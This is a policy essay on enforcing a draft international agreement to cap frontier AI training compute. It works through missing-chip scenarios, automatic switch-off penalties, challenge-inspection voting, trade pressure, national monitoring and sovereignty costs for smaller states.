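Under the draft, no penalty applies until the governing council finds a violation, which leaves time for excuses. Negotiators could borrow from the EU's trade and fishing measures and have consequences apply automatically whenever a country cannot account for some of its chips. Nobody would sell it more, and it would have to switch off a number of its declared chips until the missing ones are found.

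The number of declared chips that a country must switch off for each missing one has to reflect the chance that partners notice a hidden chip. Suppose a hidden chip earns $2.50 an hour, because its user pays extra for secrecy, and a declared chip earns $2. If partners notice half of all hidden chips, switching off one declared chip for each missing one costs the country an expected $1 an hour per hidden chip, so hiding chips still pays. Switching off three raises the expected cost to $3, which is more than the hidden chip earns.

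Innocent owners of declared data centres would lose money under this rule, which would give them a strong reason to ask questions about their neighbours. These owners often know more than the regulator does. To spare honest governments, the agreement could allow the chips to be switched back on as soon as a government opened its records and let a joint team search. Traders could still defeat the rule by keeping chips out of the original count, so the rule depends on sales records that go back to the manufacturer.

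### Five thousand missing chips

Suppose a small country joins the agreement and, on day 120, registers 20,000 H100-equivalents. Records from chip and server makers show that companies there bought 25,000. The missing 5,000 would have cost about $156 million. As one cluster, they could reach the compute threshold for the draft's ban in 2.3 days.

The draft deals in advance with some of the possible innocent explanations. If the chips broke, they still count as working until inspectors certify their destruction. If the importer sold them in lots of 16 or fewer, nobody has to monitor the lots, but there should be more than 300 buyers with receipts. If the chips left the country before the agreement began, the government has broken no rule, but another country should have them on its register.

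Another party raises the matter under Article XI. The government must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. A hidden cluster could finish two forbidden runs in that time, so this procedure is too slow to stop a run already under way. On the fifth day the government replies that the importer has closed, its director has gone abroad, and only two people in the trade ministry know anything about AI chips.

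The partners can now ask for a challenge inspection, in which foreign inspectors enter a suspected site at short notice, but they have to find the site first. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably find data centres of around 10,000 chips, but are unsure whether they can find ones with 1,000. A cluster of 5,000 chips falls between the two, so the partners may well need the host's help to find it. The best lead is electricity use, because its 625 servers would draw some 6 to 9 megawatts before cooling, and the power company knows which customers have begun to use that much.

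An honest government can hand over those records the same day, even if it has only two officials. Suppose the records point to a former textile mill. The draft's governing body, the Executive Council, approves an inspection, and the host has to give access within 24 hours. Until then, officials from another party may watch the building and search vehicles, which makes it hard to remove hundreds of heavy servers. Inspectors find 4,200 chips rented to a foreign company, and papers showing that another 800 left for a neighbouring country. The government was in breach because it had not found the cluster itself. A sensible outcome would be to move the chips to a declared site, add monitoring for a year and take up the other 800 with the neighbour.

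If a rule automatically shut off three declared chips for every missing one, 15,000 of the country's declared chips would have been shut off when the gap appeared. At $2 an hour each, their owners would lose $720,000 a day, or about $4.3 million if the government took six days to open its records. That is a heavy penalty for a theft officials knew nothing about. Negotiators could soften it with a few days' grace, but anyone running a hidden cluster could use those days too.

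A government feigning incapacity would more likely say that the power company's records were incomplete, and then argue about which inspectors to accept, since the draft gives the inspected party a say in choosing them. It would lose $720,000 a day while it argued under the automatic rule, but nothing under the draft as written until the Council acted. The Council could then demand that the country give up hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend the Protective Actions in Article XII, which range from cyber sabotage to military strikes on data centres.

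Article XII is the most worrying part of the draft for a small host. It allows force only as a last resort, when there is credible evidence of an attempt to develop superintelligence and force is necessary and proportionate. But a party can act without the Council's permission, and other parties promise not to retaliate. The Council reviews the action only afterwards, and if the United States or China had attacked, it could veto the Council's decision. Missing chips and a large electricity bill look much the same whether the government is dishonest or overwhelmed, so an agreement should require far better evidence for a strike than for a switch-off.

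### A great power that shelters its own company

The case is much harder if the host is the United States or China, the Executive Council's only initial members. The Council acts by consensus, so either country can block a challenge inspection on its own territory and, it seems, a finding that it broke the agreement.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers an agreement in which the parties cannot switch off each other's chips, and expects that great powers would then comply mainly to protect their reputations. If so, denial would be especially valuable to them, because a believable excuse protects a government's reputation and little else would hold it to the agreement.

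Suppose a Chinese laboratory uses 100,000 declared chips to train a model beyond the limit set by the ban, which takes less than three hours. Beijing says that a power fault stopped the cameras that afternoon and that its regulator is investigating. Washington asks for an inspection of the logs and the chips, and Beijing votes against it. The American government could protect a company in Virginia the same way.

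Changing the voting rule for challenge inspections would help. Scher and colleagues modelled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council vote within 12 hours to stop it. The equivalent for a council of two would be that an inspection goes ahead unless both members object. The draft's limit of 20 inspections a year in any one country would still prevent harassment. A great power could refuse inspectors entry anyway, but it would then be defying a clear rule instead of using a vote that the agreement gave it. Governments may be reluctant to accuse each other even when the rules make it easy, since no state had requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention by 2025.

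#### Reciprocal suspension

If one side cheats, the other could stop observing the cap. This threat is credible because the other side's companies would welcome being free of the cap. Suppose a government gains 3 units of benefit for each month it is alone above the cap, and would lose 20 units if the race resumed. Cheating then benefits it only if the other side takes more than about seven months to notice and respond. But a government that expects to win the race may not see its return as a loss, and everyone else would bear the danger that the agreement was meant to prevent.

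The draft contains a milder option that its commentary does not discuss. American and Chinese inspectors must both approve every training run between the two limits, anywhere in the coalition. If Beijing would not explain the afternoon's power fault, Washington could withhold approval from all such runs in China until it did. Chinese companies that had nothing to do with the violation would then press for an explanation. Beijing could let them train without approval, but only by openly breaking the agreement. But each side could also withhold approval to hold back a commercial rival, so the agreement would need to allow refusals only when the refusing side states a gap that can be checked.

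#### Trade pressure

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib argue that China will not accept a deal to slow AI that leaves it permanently in second place. They want the United States to be ready to threaten severe trade restrictions to get China to agree to mutual limits. Their proposal is about reaching an agreement, but the same pressure could help enforce one. The United States could apply it without a vote in the Council or proof of who ordered the run.

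Trade pressure is slow compared with a run that takes three hours, and it hurts exporters on both sides. China can retaliate with export restrictions of its own, as it did in 2025 with rare earths. The United States may also be using up some of its leverage. According to Faisal, one of the bills in the defence package would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The United States could then offer to resume those sales, but it could no longer threaten to stop them.

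#### Independent national monitoring

Under Article X, the United States and China each run their own verification, and the inspectorate must give both everything it learns, unfiltered, so neither could outvote the other to keep the facts from it. Parties also promise not to interfere with each other's satellites and similar means of observation, and to offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

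This seems the most useful of the three answers, because the other two depend on it. The seven-month limit in the illustration applies to detection as much as to response. National monitoring will not settle every dispute. Satellites cannot see what a data centre is computing. An intelligence service may also be sure of a violation but unable to explain why without exposing a source, which makes it hard to persuade allies to join in trade pressure. Evidence from an engineer who had defected with the data centre's logs would persuade more people.

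A stronger remedy would give each side a switch that could shut down the other's large clusters. Scher and colleagues mention this option but leave it out of their text, preferring what they call minimal deterrence. A false excuse would then gain a government little time. But a hostile power, or a hacker who stole its key, could also turn off chips that hospitals and banks depend on. Neither government seems likely to agree to this unless it was already very frightened of AI.

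### What other countries would be asked to accept

The sovereignty objection to this draft is serious. Countries outside the Executive Council may join its discussions by invitation but have no vote. The Council can amend the agreement by its own consensus, so a host could be bound by a rule it had opposed. To leave, a country must give twelve months' notice and surrender or disable its large clusters and its chip-making equipment. Finke warns that an agreement which leaves states too little sovereignty makes violations more likely, and recommends four months' notice, about as long as the fastest frontier data centre so far took to build. An easier exit would give a country less reason to stay and cheat, but it would also let a government stockpile chips as a member and then leave with them. The draft's surrender requirement is meant to prevent this.

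Commercial secrecy is a problem for the inspections. A company that wants to train a medium-sized model must show the inspectorate its code and data, and the inspectorate shares what it learns about the run with the United States and China. The draft bars inspectors from taking storage devices out of the building and requires a log of who saw what, but an Indian or French company would still expose its methods to the governments of its two strongest competitors. Its government would have an honest reason to refuse inspections, so partners could learn less from a refusal. Using inspectors from neutral countries would reduce the problem, as would limiting the first stage of inspections to serial numbers and power readings.

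The burden on poorer states depends mostly on the thresholds the agreement sets. A university with three eight-chip servers in one building would exceed the 16-chip limit and need a declared facility with monitoring. Scher and colleagues suggest that owners of small clusters move them to a larger data centre and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. That is reasonable where the connection is good and the larger centre is in the same country. If the only nearby country with enough inspectors is a richer one, the university's chips would move there, along with the jobs and tax revenue that come with them. Negotiators could prevent some of this by paying for a shared regional inspectorate, so that several small states could together meet the minimum number of inspectors.
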